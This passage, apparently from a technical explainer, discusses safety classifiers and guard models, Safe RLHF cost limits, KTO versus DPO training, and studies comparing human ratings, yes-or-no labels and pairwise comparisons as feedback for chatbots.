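Safety benchmarks usually contain far more harmful text than ordinary traffic does, so they resemble the right-hand column. A developer who wants to improve the results in the left-hand column should start by reducing false alarms. Catching all 100 harmful outputs would raise the share of correct flags only to 17%, but cutting the false-alarm rate to 0.5% would raise it to 65%.

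Lowering a model's false-alarm rate can make it miss many more unsafe texts. In *Reasoning's Razor*, Chegini, Kazemi and colleagues (2025) trained a Llama model to detect unsafe prompts and answers. When the model reasoned in writing before giving its verdict, it caught 76.9% of unsafe texts at the usual threshold of 0.5, but it also flagged 15.3% of safe ones. When the researchers raised the threshold until it flagged at most 1% of safe texts, it caught only 13.8% of unsafe ones, compared with 40.0% when it answered without reasoning.

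Reasoning improved overall accuracy, but it also pushed the scores towards 0 or 1, even when the verdict was wrong. One model gave a safe text a 9% chance of being unsafe at the start of its reasoning and 99% by the end, and no threshold can separate a mistaken 0.99 from a correct one. Combining the scores produced with and without reasoning kept most of the advantages of each. Asking the model to state its confidence in words worked much worse than reading off the probability, and on several datasets it caught nothing at a 1% false-alarm rate.

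### What developers do with the classifier

Developers can use yes-or-no labels to filter the text a language model learns from. Each false alarm removes only one document, which seems a minor loss unless the mistakes are concentrated in one kind of text. A filter biased against African American English, for example, would leave the language model with much less of the dialect to learn from.

A classifier used as a guard model blocks prompts or answers while people are using the chatbot. False alarms matter more in this role because they stop users from getting answers to harmless questions.

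A system can also generate several answers and show the one with the lowest harm score. Poor calibration matters little here because the classifier only has to rank the answers correctly. But the answers could all be dangerous, so the system also needs a cutoff score above which it won't show an answer.

Finally, the classifier can supply a reward for reinforcement learning, in which a model produces outputs and training makes the highly rewarded ones more likely. This use requires the most accuracy from the classifier, because training will make a chatbot more likely to give any harmful answers that the classifier mistakes for safe ones. A guard model's mistakes affect only the texts that trigger them. Developers also need to reward helpfulness, or the chatbot could learn to refuse everything.

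A correct label can itself serve as the reward when the model in training is a classifier. Ferrao and colleagues had a language model reason about what a user wanted and then label the prompt, 16 times for each prompt. A wrong label earned nothing. The training method, GRPO, compares each attempt with the rest of its group. Afanasyev and Iov (2026), in *SLIME*, give the formula:

advantage = (reward − group mean) / group standard deviation

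If 4 of 16 attempts get a reward of 1 and the others get 0, each correct attempt has an advantage of 1.73 and each wrong one has −0.58. If all 16 are correct or all 16 are wrong, every advantage is zero, so the model learns nothing from prompts that are too easy or too hard.

The resulting classifier had an average F1 of 0.818 on five benchmarks. The same starting model averaged 0.792 when it was trained to copy the annotators' labels and their descriptions of the user's intent. Ferrao and colleagues then added a reward for describing the intent correctly, which raised F1 to 0.836. The labels covered only 1,275 prompts.

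### Guard models that read the policy

A traditional classifier is trained on labelled texts, without the guidelines its annotators followed. It learns only from the differences between texts labelled safe and unsafe, so if the guidelines change, somebody has to relabel the examples and train it again. OpenAI's *Introducing gpt-oss-safeguard* (2025) presents two models, with about 120 billion and 20 billion parameters, that instead take a written policy as input each time they classify a text. A gaming forum, for instance, could give them a rule about posts that discuss cheating and later revise it without retraining the model. In the *CourtGuard* (2026) tests, one part of the prompt contains the policy, and another contains the user's request and the chatbot's answer. The model then writes out its reasoning and gives a verdict.

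These models still depend on labels. OpenAI trained the internal tool they are based on by rewarding it for matching the judgements of human experts, and tests such models against gold labels. In OpenAI's *Performance and baseline evaluations of gpt-oss-safeguard-120b and gpt-oss-safeguard-20b* (2025), the larger model judged each text under several policies at once and got all of them right 46.3% of the time. The internal tool scored 52.2%, and the original gpt-oss model of the same size scored 32.5%. The test is harsh because one wrong judgement fails the whole text. A model that was right 88% of the time on each of six independent policies would also score about 46%.

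OpenAI reports that classifiers trained on tens of thousands of good labels can still do better than gpt-oss-safeguard, especially on complex risks. The classifiers are also much faster, so for subjects such as biology and self-harm, the company runs a small classifier first and sends only the texts it flags to the slower model.

To see why this helps, suppose that 100 of 10,000 outputs are harmful, and that the first classifier catches 99 of them and flags 10% of the safe ones. The slower model then has to read only 1,089 texts, 9% of which are harmful. If it catches 90% of those and wrongly flags 5% of the rest, about 64% of its flags are correct, compared with 15% if it read all 10,000. The real figure would be lower if both models tended to make the same mistakes. Even with the first classifier filtering the texts, safety reasoning has used as much as 16% of total computation in some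 of OpenAI's launches.

Ferrao and colleagues compared several current guard models on the same five benchmarks. Average F1 ranged from 0.691 for Llama Guard 4 to 0.809 for Nemotron Safety 4B, with gpt-oss-safeguard-120b at 0.807. GPT-5.4, a general-purpose model not specially trained as a guard, scored 0.815. In *AdaGuard* (2026), which also tested models on written policies they hadn't seen in training, the general-purpose Gemma-4-26B matched the paper's own specialised guard with an F1 of 90.3%. The smaller gpt-oss-safeguard scored 90.5%. General-purpose models have therefore largely caught up in accuracy, and the main reason to train a guard model now is to get a small, fast one.

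A guard model's score also depends on the policy it is given. On ToxicChat, a benchmark of real users' prompts, OpenAI measured an F1 of 79.3% for gpt-oss-safeguard-120b, while Ferrao and colleagues measured 64.3%. The most likely reason is that the two teams gave it different instructions, although their test samples may have differed too.

Other recent work tries to keep the benefits of reasoning without the delay. *DT-Guard* (2026) trains on written reasoning, but the finished model outputs only the user's intent, the risk category and the verdict. *RealGuard* (2026) does the intermediate steps in internal numbers instead of words, and a separate component can turn them into an explanation on request. Both papers measure accuracy by F1, so they don't show how much harmful text these models would catch at a false-alarm rate of 1%.

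### A label as a limit

Safety usually conflicts with helpfulness when a chatbot is trained. *Safe RLHF* (Dai, Pan and colleagues, 2023) uses labels to set a limit on harm. Subtracting a harm score from a helpfulness score would be simpler, but then a sufficiently helpful answer can make up for being dangerous.

As in BeaverTails, annotators labelled each answer safe or harmful and compared answers separately for helpfulness and harm. The researchers trained a reward model R on the helpfulness comparisons and a cost model C on the harm comparisons and the safe-or-harmful labels. C gives more harmful answers higher scores.

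Comparisons alone can't establish which costs are acceptable. Under the usual statistical model, the probability that annotators find one answer worse than another depends only on the difference between the two costs, so adding 100 to every cost would change nothing. The cost model's loss therefore has two further terms for the labels:

loss = −log σ(C_worse − C_better) − log σ(s_worse × C_worse) − log σ(s_better × C_better)

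Here, s is +1 for an answer labelled harmful and −1 for one labelled safe. Suppose annotators find answer A worse than answer B, and label A harmful and B safe. The table shows the loss for three pairs of costs, where the costs in each pair differ by two points.

| Cost of A | Cost of B | Loss from the comparison | Loss from the labels | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 1 | 0.13 | 1.36 | 1.49 |
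| 1 | −1 | 0.13 | 0.63 | 0.75 |
| −1 | −3 | 0.13 | 1.36 | 1.49 |

All three pairs fit the comparison equally well, but the pair with zero between its two answers fits the labels best. Dai and colleagues interpret each label as a comparison with an imaginary answer exactly on the border between safe and harmful, with a cost of zero. A "harmful" label means an answer is worse than this borderline one. The zero point comes from the annotators' guidelines, so a stricter definition of harm would move it.

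The chatbot's training then has to solve this problem:

maximise the average of R, while keeping the average of C + d at or below 0

The developer can make the limit stricter by raising d. In practice, training maximises R − λC and adjusts the multiplier λ along the way. λ rises when the average cost is above the limit, so harm counts for more, and falls when the cost is below it, so training can focus on helpfulness. If λ were fixed, the zero point would have no effect, because adding a constant to every cost would lower every answer's score equally.

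Dai and colleagues tested seven fixed weights from 0.01 to 100. Very low and very high weights improved one goal at the expense of the other, and moderate weights still did worse than the adjustable multiplier, according to GPT-4. After three rounds of training, the share of answers that people labelled harmful fell from 53.08% to 2.45% on test prompts, many of them deliberately provocative.

The labels alone weren't enough. When the researchers used a plain safety classifier's scores as the cost, training reduced harm much less. A likely reason is that a classifier is trained only to separate harmful answers from safe ones. This does little to teach it the difference between a bad answer and a terrible one, so the chatbot can't learn from its scores which changes would be improvements. Comparisons between two harmful answers provide this information.

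A limit on the average cost also allows some very harmful answers. If nine answers have a cost of −1 and the tenth has a cost of 8, the average is −0.1, which meets a limit of zero. *Enhancing Safety in Reinforcement Learning with Human Feedback via Rectified Policy Optimization* (2024) calls this "safety compensation". Dai and colleagues originally wanted every answer to have a cost of zero or less, but they limited the average instead because the stricter condition is hard to enforce in reinforcement learning.

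Several later methods change this part of the design. *Safe Inference-Time Alignment via Lagrangian Reward Augmentation* (2026) describes one that requires the limit to hold with high probability and another that constrains the whole distribution of costs. Its own method leaves the chatbot unchanged and applies the trade-off between reward and cost as the chatbot writes. *Certifiable Safe RLHF* (2025) replaces the adjustable multiplier with a fixed penalty. None of these changes helps if the cost model is wrong. In the second and third rounds of the original experiment, the cost model put about one answer in seven on the wrong side of zero.

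### Training directly on labels

A developer can also train a chatbot directly on labels, without a separate reward or cost model. The best-known method is Kahneman-Tversky Optimization (KTO), which needs only a label for each output, desirable or undesirable. *KTO* (Ethayarajh, Xu and colleagues, 2024) presents it as an alternative to Direct Preference Optimization (DPO), the standard method for training on comparisons.

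Both methods start from the same idea. Suppose a developer wants to maximise some reward R(x, y) for answering prompt x with output y, minus a penalty of strength β for drifting away from the original model. The best possible model has a known formula:

new probability of y = original probability of y × e^(R(x, y)/β) / Z(x)

Z(x) is whatever number makes the probabilities for prompt x add up to 1. Taking logarithms and calling the log of the ratio r gives

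r = log(new probability / original probability) = R(x, y)/β − log Z(x).

This log ratio is the implied reward. If a model has become 3.3 times as likely to write an answer, the implied reward for that answer is about 1.2, the natural log of 3.3. Nobody has to train a separate reward model, because the two sets of probabilities are enough to calculate the reward.

The difficulty is Z(x), which is impractical to calculate. In DPO it cancels out. The loss for a comparison is −log σ(β(r_better − r_worse)), and both outputs answer the same prompt, so log Z(x) disappears from the difference. A labelled output has no partner, so KTO subtracts a reference point z instead:

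1. Take the average implied reward of the answers the new model would itself give to the prompt. This is z. It also contains −log Z(x), so β(r − z) equals R(x, y) minus the average R of the model's own answers. The result shows how much better or worse than usual the output is.
2. Convert this into a value between 0 and 1. For a desirable output the value is σ(β(r − z)), and for an undesirable one it is σ(β(z − r)).
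3. Multiply the value by a weight, w_D for desirable outputs or w_U for undesirable ones.
4. Subtract the result from the weight to get the loss:

desirable: loss = w_D × [1 − σ(β(r − z))]

undesirable: loss = w_U × σ(β(r − z))

Suppose that β is 1, the reference point is 0.2, the implied reward is 1.2 and both weights are 1. The implied reward exceeds the reference point by 1, and σ(1) is 0.73. The loss is 0.27 if the annotator labelled the output desirable and 0.73 if they labelled it undesirable. Training makes the output more likely after a desirable label and less likely after an undesirable one, and the gradient is the same size for either label.

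The reference point, z, has to be estimated. Having the model write new answers at every step would be slow, so Ethayarajh and colleagues pair each prompt in a small batch with the answer to a different prompt, average the implied rewards and replace any negative result with zero. Every example in the batch then shares the same z, so the cancellation in step 1 is only approximate. Removing the reference point still lowered accuracy on GSM8K, a set of school mathematics problems, by 4 percentage points.

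KTO is named after the psychologists Daniel Kahneman and Amos Tversky, who found that people judge outcomes as gains or losses from a reference point and usually feel losses more strongly. In their formula, a typical person weighs a loss about 2.25 times as heavily as an equal gain. KTO keeps the reference point and the separate weights for gains and losses, but replaces the original curve with σ because that curve makes training unstable. Ethayarajh and colleagues acknowledge that a theory of gambling for money almost certainly doesn't describe how people judge text, so KTO's performance is a better argument for it than the theory is.

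The two weights also compensate for unequal numbers of labels. Ethayarajh and colleagues recommend giving the desirable examples 1 to 1.5 times the total weight of the undesirable ones. If there is one desirable example for every ten undesirable ones and w_U is 1, w_D should be between 10 and 15. They suggest giving undesirable examples more total weight when avoiding toxic output matters most.

### What KTO ignores

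For harm labels, an important difference between KTO's loss and cross-entropy is that KTO's loss gives a much weaker correction when the model strongly favours an output that an annotator labelled undesirable. If β(r − z) is 5 for that output, the slope of KTO's loss is σ(5) × (1 − σ(5)), or 0.0066. For a classifier whose score of 5 contradicts the label, the slope of cross-entropy is 0.993, about 150 times larger.

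Ethayarajh and colleagues see this as a possible advantage, since an example that contradicts the model so sharply may have the wrong label. They also acknowledge that KTO could ignore difficult but important examples, and suggest a lower β and longer training to counter this. The risk is particularly serious for safety, because a developer would want to correct a dangerous answer that the model strongly favours.

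KTO also loses information about disagreement. If 60% of annotators label an output desirable and the two weights are equal, the average loss is 0.6 − 0.2σ(β(r − z)), which keeps falling as the output becomes more likely. Cross-entropy with a soft label of 0.6 is lowest at a predicted probability of 0.6. Ethayarajh and colleagues note that KTO resolves contradictory feedback in favour of the majority, which conflicts with many theories of fairness.

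Jung, Han and colleagues (2024), in *Binary Classifier Optimization for Large Language Model Alignment*, instead treat the implied reward as the score s of a yes-or-no classifier and return to training with cross-entropy. They show that this also reduces the DPO loss, because the classifier's combined loss on a good output and a bad one is always larger than the DPO loss on the pair. This holds because σ(a) × σ(b) is smaller than σ(a + b) for any two numbers a and b. Their method performed about as well as DPO and KTO on paired data.

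### Results, and where the labels came from

In 2024, Ethayarajh and colleagues compared KTO with DPO on models with 1 billion to 30 billion parameters, using GPT-4 to judge the models' answers against reference answers from the dataset. KTO matched or exceeded DPO at every size, with a clear advantage for some of the Llama models and no significant difference for the Pythia models. With another model, replacing DPO with KTO raised accuracy on GSM8K from 40.0% to 53.5%. A Llama model with 7 billion parameters still did better with KTO than with DPO after the researchers discarded 90% of the desirable examples.

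However, most of the labels in these experiments came from comparisons. The researchers assumed that the winner of each pair was desirable and the loser undesirable, and trained on the two separately. They call this assumption naive. The worse of two good answers gets labelled "undesirable", and if two answers both recommend drugging the neighbour's dog, one of them still gets labelled "desirable". KTO might also have benefited from training on a better and a worse answer to the same prompt, even though its loss treats them separately.

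Ethayarajh and colleagues addressed the second problem by keeping only one output per prompt. On the OpenAssistant dataset, this removed 72% of the training data. The resulting KTO model won 63.1% of its comparisons with the reference answers, against 60.0% for DPO with all the pairs and 65.2% for KTO with all the outputs. The margins of error are nearly four points either way, so the test shows that KTO works without paired outputs but doesn't show that it beats DPO. On a second dataset, the version with one output per prompt reached 50.0% on GSM8K, still well above DPO's 40.0%.

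This reply is convincing about the pairing, but it doesn't settle whether labels from annotators who see only one output would work equally well, because outputs were still labeled "undesirable" for losing a comparison.

*Function-Level Execution Feedback for Code Preference Optimization* (2026) comes closer to a proper test because its labels didn't come from comparisons. A program passes or fails its tests regardless of how other programs do. The study trained one model with KTO on individual programs labelled "pass" or "fail", and another with DPO on pairs of one passing and one failing program from the same collection. KTO did better on five of seven measures and DPO on the other two, with a largest gap of 1.2 percentage points. Since the labels came from tests, the result doesn't show how well KTO works when human annotators make mistakes or disagree.

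KTO's early advantage over DPO has mostly disappeared in broader comparisons. *Mechanistic Analysis of Alignment Algorithms in Language Models* (2026) tested both methods on several small models:

| Average score | Before training | DPO | KTO |
|---|---|---|---|
| SmolLM-3B | 4.84 | 4.70 | 4.70 |
| Llama-3.2-3B | 6.33 | 6.45 | 6.31 |
| Qwen3-4B-Instruct | 7.35 | 7.39 | 7.28 |

The two methods performed almost equally well, and neither improved much on the original models, so these tests may be poor at revealing differences between the two methods.

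DPO has weaknesses that training on single outputs can avoid. Its loss depends only on the gap between two outputs, so, as Afanasyev and Iov point out, a model can reduce it by making the good answer less likely, as long as the bad answer's probability falls by a larger factor. With β at 1 and implied rewards of −2 for the good answer and −5 for the bad one, the DPO loss is only 0.05, even though the model has become about seven times less likely to write the good answer. KTO's loss on the good answer would be at least 0.88. *Enhancing Tool Learning in Large Language Models with Hierarchical Error Checklists* (2025) describes another failure, in which the good and bad answers differ by a single setting in a command. DPO learns from the difference between the two answers, so most of the training signal cancels out when they are almost identical.

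Single labels can also train diffusion language models, which refine a whole passage in parallel instead of writing one word after another. *Aligning Diffusion Language Models via Unpaired Preference Optimization* (Jindal, Sang and colleagues, 2025) adapted KTO to these models. An automatic judge rated the trained model's output above the original's in 65.9% of cases on one dataset and 62.3% on another. Desirable examples improved the model more than undesirable ones did, which is a drawback for projects whose labels mostly record what a chatbot shouldn't say.

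Ethayarajh and colleagues recommend KTO when feedback already consists of yes-or-no labels, especially if one label is much more common than the other. They expect DPO to do better on comparisons that are consistent and contain few mistakes. The later results support using KTO for yes-or-no labels, so a team with good labels has little reason to turn them into pairs for DPO.

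## Does a comparison tell us more than a label?

A team starting without feedback can ask annotators to label each answer or to pick the better of two. Many developers choose comparisons, partly because they expect people to find them easier and make them more consistently. The evidence for this is mixed, and the two formats measure different things, since a comparison ranks two answers and a label records whether a single answer meets a threshold.

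### Scores without a zero

Most reward models trained on comparisons use a formula that the statisticians Ralph Bradley and Milton Terry published in 1952. Every output gets a score r, and the probability that an annotator prefers output A to output B is

P(A preferred to B) = e^(r_A) / (e^(r_A) + e^(r_B)) = σ(r_A − r_B),

where σ is again the logistic function. Equal scores give a probability of 50%, a lead of one point gives 73%, and a lead of two points gives 88%. Training adjusts the scores to reduce

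loss = −log σ(r_better − r_worse).

If every score rises by a constant c, the loss becomes

−log σ((r_better + c) − (r_worse + c)) = −log σ(r_better − r_worse),

and the constant disappears, which is why Dai and colleagues needed safe-or-harmful labels to fix the zero point of their cost model.

*From Approximation to Emergence* (2026) points out that the constant can even differ from prompt to prompt, because both outputs in a comparison normally answer the same prompt. A reward model could add 50 points to every answer about blocked sinks and subtract 50 from every answer about pasta without changing its loss. A real model probably wouldn't shift its scores that far, since it uses the same parameters for all prompts, but nothing in the comparisons prevents it. Comparing answers to different prompts is one remedy, although it still doesn't set a zero point for the scores. *Rethinking Bradley-Terry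 Models in Preference-Based Reward Modeling* (2024) found that such comparisons produced better reward models than same-prompt comparisons, in tests that used an existing reward model in place of human judges.

In the barking dog example, a reward model would learn to score the garden hose answer above the sleeping tablet answer, but a developer could not tell from the comparison that the hose answer should not be shown to a user.

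Labels have the opposite weakness. Suppose that a user asks how to unblock a sink. Answer C recommends a plunger, and answer D recommends a plunger and explains how to cover the overflow hole so that it works. An annotator labels both safe. If s is a classifier's harm score, its loss on the two labels is

loss = −log σ(−s_C) − log σ(−s_D),

which stays the same if the two scores change places. The labels give no reason to put either answer first. If 5% of answers are harmful, two randomly chosen answers will have the same label 90.5% of the time, and even if half are harmful, they will have the same label half the time.

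Answers can be ranked by collecting many harmful-or-not labels for each one, but this is a poor method when all the answers are far from the boundary between harmful and harmless. Suppose that annotators label an answer with score s harmful with probability σ(s), and that they pick the worse of two answers with probability σ(difference in s). Two answers with scores of 4 and 3 will then be labeled harmful 98% and 95% of the time. It would take about 290 labels for each answer to separate the two by two standard errors, but only about 15 comparisons between them. These numbers depend on people being equally noisy at both tasks, which may not be true.

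### Adding a "neither" option

An annotator who sees only the two harmful answers about the dog should be able to reject both, but Kirk and colleagues observed that this option is usually missing. Even projects that offer it may not use the result. Annotators for *HelpSteer2-Preference* (2024), a dataset from the chip company Nvidia, could answer "Neither response is valid", but the team removed those examples before training.

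Rho and Lee (2025), in *Best of mini-N in-loop Sampling*, instead use rejections to find the zero point. Their model treats "reject everything" as an extra answer with a score of 0. For answers with scores R₁, …, R_J, the probabilities are

P(choose answer i) = e^(R_i) / (1 + e^(R₁) + … + e^(R_J))

P(reject all) = 1 / (1 + e^(R₁) + … + e^(R_J)).

The table shows what this means for two pairs of answers, where A leads B by one point in each.

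| Scores of A and B | Chooses A | Chooses B | Rejects both | Chooses A, if not rejecting both |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 and 1 | 67% | 24% | 9% | 73% |
| −2 and −3 | 11% | 4% | 84% | 73% |

An ordinary comparison produces only the last column, so it can't distinguish two good answers from two terrible ones. With the extra option, a positive score means people would accept the answer more than half the time if it were the only one offered.

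This matters when a system writes many answers and shows the one with the highest score. In Rho and Lee's experiments, the number of unacceptable answers that an ordinary reward model let through more than doubled as the number of candidates rose from 1 to 32. Their system writes a small batch of answers and checks whether any scores above a threshold. If none does, it writes another batch or gives up. When they tuned it for reliability, it let through 70% fewer unacceptable answers in a test on film-review sentiment.

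A "neither" option still gives less information than labelling both answers, because an annotator who chooses A hasn't shown whether B was acceptable. The threshold for an acceptable answer also shifts with the prompt, since people expect more precision from a factual answer than from a poem. That is sensible for quality in general, but a developer enforcing a safety policy would usually want guidelines that apply the same threshold to every prompt.

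A comparison doesn't record how good either answer is, and this can affect training too. *AIR* (2025) trained chatbots with DPO on pairs of answers that also had individual scores. Pairs in which the better answer scored at least 8 beat pairs in which it scored 6 or less by 9.35 points over all benchmarks, even though the gaps between the two answers were similar. So a chatbot learns more from a pair scored 9 and 7 than from a pair scored 3 and 1. A team that has collected only comparisons can't tell these two kinds of pairs apart.

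### Are people more consistent when they compare?

Kreutzer, Uyheng and Riezler (2018), in *Reliability and Learnability of Human Bandit Feedback for Sequence-to-Sequence Reinforcement Learning*, tested the common belief that comparisons are more reliable than ratings. They collected 400 pairs of machine translations of sentences from German TED talks. Sixteen university students rated the 800 translations one at a time from 1 (very bad) to 5 (very good). Fourteen students compared the pairs and could also answer "no preference". A quarter of the material came up twice, to test whether people agreed with themselves. The figures below are Krippendorff's alpha, which measures agreement corrected for chance.

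| | Five-point ratings | Comparisons |
|---|---|---|
| Agreement between people | 0.23 | 0.24 |
| After standardising each person's ratings | 0.28 | – |
| Only the most self-consistent people | 0.51 (8 people) | 0.39 (5 people) |
| Without the most divisive items | 0.32 | 0.35 |
| Agreement of people with themselves | 0.40 | 0.51 |

Agreement between people was low and almost identical for ratings and comparisons. Standardising the ratings helped because some people rate generously and others strictly. It subtracts each person's average rating and divides by the spread of their ratings, so a 4 from someone who usually gives 4s no longer counts as praise. Comparisons have no equivalent correction.

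People agreed with themselves more when they compared translations than when they rated them, but the difference wasn't statistically significant (p = 0.16), and with only 30 participants the study could easily have missed a real one. The students also found comparing a little easier (5.7 out of 10 for ease, against 4.8 for rating), though they had trouble with pairs that were similar or similarly bad. When they answered "no preference", the researchers couldn't tell whether both translations were good or both were bad.

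The filtered figures are harder to interpret because the researchers used a different cut-off for each format to decide who was self-consistent enough, and chose the cut-offs after seeing the results. A later article, *Offline Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback in Real-World Sequence-to-Sequence Tasks* (Kreutzer, Riezler and Lawrence, 2020), quotes only the 0.51 and the 0.39, and concludes that the belief that comparisons are easier "turned out to be false" for translation. The full results support the weaker conclusion that neither format was clearly more reliable.

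Ratings did work better than comparisons when the researchers trained reward models. They checked each model's scores against the number of edits needed to turn a translation into a human one. The rank correlation with quality was 0.22 for a model trained on ratings and 0.13 for a Bradley-Terry model trained on comparisons. Using only judgments from the self-consistent people raised the correlation to 0.23 for ratings and left it at 0.13 for comparisons.

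The students' inconsistency can't fully explain the gap, which was just as wide (0.26 against 0.13) when the researchers replaced their judgements with simulated ones based on reference translations. When they used the reward models to train a translation system, its score on BLEU, a measure of overlap with human translations, rose from 27.0 to 28.1 with ratings and to 27.8 with comparisons. These gains are small, and they didn't come from human judgements alone. To avoid overfitting, the team drew about four fifths of the reward models' training batches from a separate collection with simulated scores.

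A larger study of sentiment found comparisons more reliable than ratings. In *Best-Worst Scaling More Reliable than Rating Scales*, Kiritchenko and Mohammad (2017) had crowdworkers judge 3,207 English words and short phrases in two ways. In the first, 20 people rated each term from −4 (extremely negative) to 4 (extremely positive). In the second, called best-worst scaling, people saw four terms at a time and picked the most positive and the most negative. If someone shown A, B, C and D picks A as most positive and D as most negative, those two answers settle five of the six possible comparisons, leaving only B against C. A term's score is the percentage of times people picked it as most positive minus the percentage of times they picked it as most negative.

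The researchers measured reliability by repeatedly splitting the judgements into random halves and comparing how the two halves ordered the terms. The correlation was 0.98 for best-worst scaling and 0.95 for ratings. The difference was largest for positive phrases containing a negative word, such as "nothing wrong", where the correlation was 0.79 for best-worst scaling and 0.17 for ratings. When the same person rated the same term twice on the nine-point scale, the two ratings differed 37% of the time, by an average of 1.27 points.

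Kiritchenko and Mohammad report that best-worst scaling matched the reliability of the full set of ratings with only 30% as many annotations. But each best-worst annotation requires reading four terms and giving two answers, so annotators gave only 40% fewer answers and read 20% more terms. Reading four words takes a second or two, but reading four chatbot responses of 300 words each takes several minutes, so best-worst scaling could easily take longer than rating when the items are long.

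The test also measures only whether a format puts terms in the right order, and best-worst scores have no fixed neutral point. A score of 0 means that people picked a term as most positive as often as most negative, so it marks the middle of that list. In a list of only insults, the mildest would get positive scores. The rating scale, by contrast, had a midpoint that the instructions defined as "not at all positive or negative".

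### What the theory depends on

Mathematical results don't settle which format is better, because they depend on how noisy and biased people are at each task. *Provable Benefits of Policy Learning from Human Preferences in Contextual Bandit Problems* (Ji, Wang and colleagues, 2023) studies a program that has to choose good actions using a fixed set of past judgements. It assumes that annotators' ratings are distorted but keep the right order on average. In its main example, an action with a true value of r between 0 and 1 gets an average rating of r², which shrinks the differences between bad options. True values of 0.1 and 0.2, for instance, become average ratings of 0.01 and 0.04.

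With this distortion, the program's error shrinks in proportion to 1/n^(1/4), where n is the number of ratings. If people make comparisons exactly as the Bradley-Terry model describes, the error shrinks in proportion to 1/n^(1/2), where n is the number of comparisons. Halving the error therefore takes 16 times as many ratings but only four times as many comparisons.

This first result gives comparisons an easy win, since it assumes that only ratings are distorted. The paper then applies the same distortion to both and asks how many judgements are needed to find the better of two actions. The answer is

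(ratings needed) / (comparisons needed) < 0.25 × (noise variance of the ratings),

so ratings need fewer judgements whenever their noise variance is 4 or less. On a scale from 0 to 1, a variance of 4 is enormous, so this sounds like a decisive victory for ratings. However, the model also makes comparisons very noisy. Because true values can differ by 1 at most, annotators would choose the best possible action over the worst possible one only 73% of the time. People can surely do better than that when one answer recommends drugging a dog and the other recommends talking to its owner.

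The researchers infer from the practical success of comparisons that people are less biased and more certain when they compare. That's a reasonable guess, but the evidence is indirect because many other things changed when developers began to train chatbots on comparisons.

Asking annotators how much better the winner is would describe the gap between two answers but not their level. Even the gap might not be worth recording, since Xu and colleagues found that dropping the strength of each preference can improve a ranking. But in their model, the chance that someone expresses a strong preference rather than a weak one doesn't depend on how far apart the two items are. The strengths are therefore pure noise, and removing them can only help. If annotators answer "much better" more often when the gap is wide, as one would expect, the strengths contain real information, and the result may not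 hold.

### Rating and comparing the same answers

If ratings and comparisons measured the same thing, the higher-rated answer should win the comparison. Bansal, Dang and Grover (2023) tested this in *Peering Through Preferences* with answers from Alpaca-7B, a small chatbot. Annotators rated answers from 1 to 7 and separately compared pairs of them, with "equal" as a third option. Across 500 pairs, the order implied by the ratings differed from the direct comparison 59.4% of the time.

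Most of these differences were ties in one format only:

| Result for the pair | Share of the 500 pairs |
|---|---|
| Same result in both formats | 40.6% |
| Equal ratings, but one answer won the comparison | 27.5% |
| Different ratings, but "equal" in the comparison | 17.5% |
| Opposite winners | 14.2% |

Outright reversals are therefore much less common than the headline figure suggests, but they still make up about a third of the cases in which both formats produced a winner. Random answers would produce reversals in half of those cases.

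Part of the inconsistency is probably ordinary disagreement between people. Bansal and colleagues checked one annotator's comparisons against the majority of three others and found 62.7% agreement, counting a tie on one side as half an agreement. By the same rule, the ratings and comparisons agree 63.1% of the time, so changing the format seems to have made about as much difference as changing the annotator. The answers in inconsistent pairs also tended to be closer in quality, and people are likely to waver between similar answers.

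Some reversals seem to come from the format, because seeing a second answer can apparently change which qualities an annotator notices. In one example, people who compared two answers preferred the denser one because the other was dull. People who rated the answers individually marked the dense one down for its density and for not following the instructions.

The researchers also tested whether the feedback format matters for training. They trained one reward model on 24,600 ratings and another on 46,500 comparisons, all from the language model GPT-3.5. Alpaca-7B generated 64 answers to each of 553 new prompts, and each reward model selected the answer it scored highest. Human annotators then judged the selected answers against those of an older OpenAI model, using both ratings and comparisons.

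| Gain in win rate over the original chatbot | Judged by comparisons | Judged by ratings |
|---|---|---|
| Reward model trained on comparisons | 11.2 points | 4.3 points |
| Reward model trained on ratings | 5.3 points | 5.0 points |

Bansal and colleagues conclude that each format favours models trained with it, but their results support this only for comparisons. The model trained on comparisons gained twice as much as the model trained on ratings when both were judged by comparisons, though it also had almost twice as many training examples. The model trained on ratings led by 0.7 points when both were judged by ratings, which is far too small a difference to mean anything with 553 prompts. Still, a developer who trains a chatbot on comparisons is likely to get a more flattering result by testing it with comparisons than by testing it some other way.

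Both this study and the translation study used graded ratings, not yes-or-no labels, so their agreement and consistency figures don't apply directly to labels, but some of the reasoning does. Ties would be much more common with two classes than with seven, because every pair of safe answers would be tied. Annotators also differ in strictness when they label answers, as they do when they rate them, and a team can correct for this by estimating each person's error rates.

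### More wins, fewer satisfactory answers

Li, Xiao and colleagues (2024) directly tested yes-or-no labels against comparisons in *HRLAIF*. They trained a chatbot by reinforcement learning on comparisons made by ChatGPT, and had a team of about 20 people evaluate it on 240 Chinese prompts. The evaluators didn't know which model had written which answer. For every pair of answers, they picked a winner or declared a tie, and labelled each answer satisfactory if it was honest, harmless and useful, or unsatisfactory if it wasn't.

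| | Satisfactory answers | Win rate against the original |
|---|---|---|
| Original chatbot | 62.9% | 50% |
| Midway through training | 58.3% | 58.1% |
| Late in training | 54.6% | 54.4% |
| Midway, with the revised method | 65.0% | 56.9% |

Midway through training, the chatbot won most of its comparisons with the original but gave 11 fewer satisfactory answers to the 240 prompts. Chance could explain part of that drop, but the decline continued as training went on. The chatbot's average score on four standard tests of knowledge, mathematics and programming also fell, from 47.3 to 39.4.

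The researchers found that training had mostly improved the style of answers that were already satisfactory. When asked for the total cost of a $25 haircut with a 15% tip, both versions of the chatbot correctly answered $28.75, but the trained version also showed the calculation, and the evaluators preferred its answer. Adding detail made other answers worse. When asked for the next line of a classical poem, the trained version added a long commentary with mistakes in it, and the evaluators labelled the answer unsatisfactory.

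A win rate counts every win equally, however small. Suppose a new chatbot is slightly clearer than the old one on 60 prompts out of 100, no different on 30, and badly wrong on ten that the old one got right. Its win rate is 75%, counting ties as half, but it gives ten fewer satisfactory answers. A developer who cares about serious failures could easily miss these in the win rate but would notice them in the labels.

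Which training method was better even depended on the measure. The revised method produced more satisfactory answers than the basic one but had a slightly lower win rate. On the 20 safety prompts, however, the two measures were consistent. Both methods raised the share of satisfactory answers and won more than 60% of comparisons with the original.

The label is also incomplete, because it doesn't change when the haircut answer shows the calculation, although readers clearly liked seeing it. A team that judged chatbots only by the share of satisfactory answers would have no reason to improve an answer that was already satisfactory.

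### Label first, then compare

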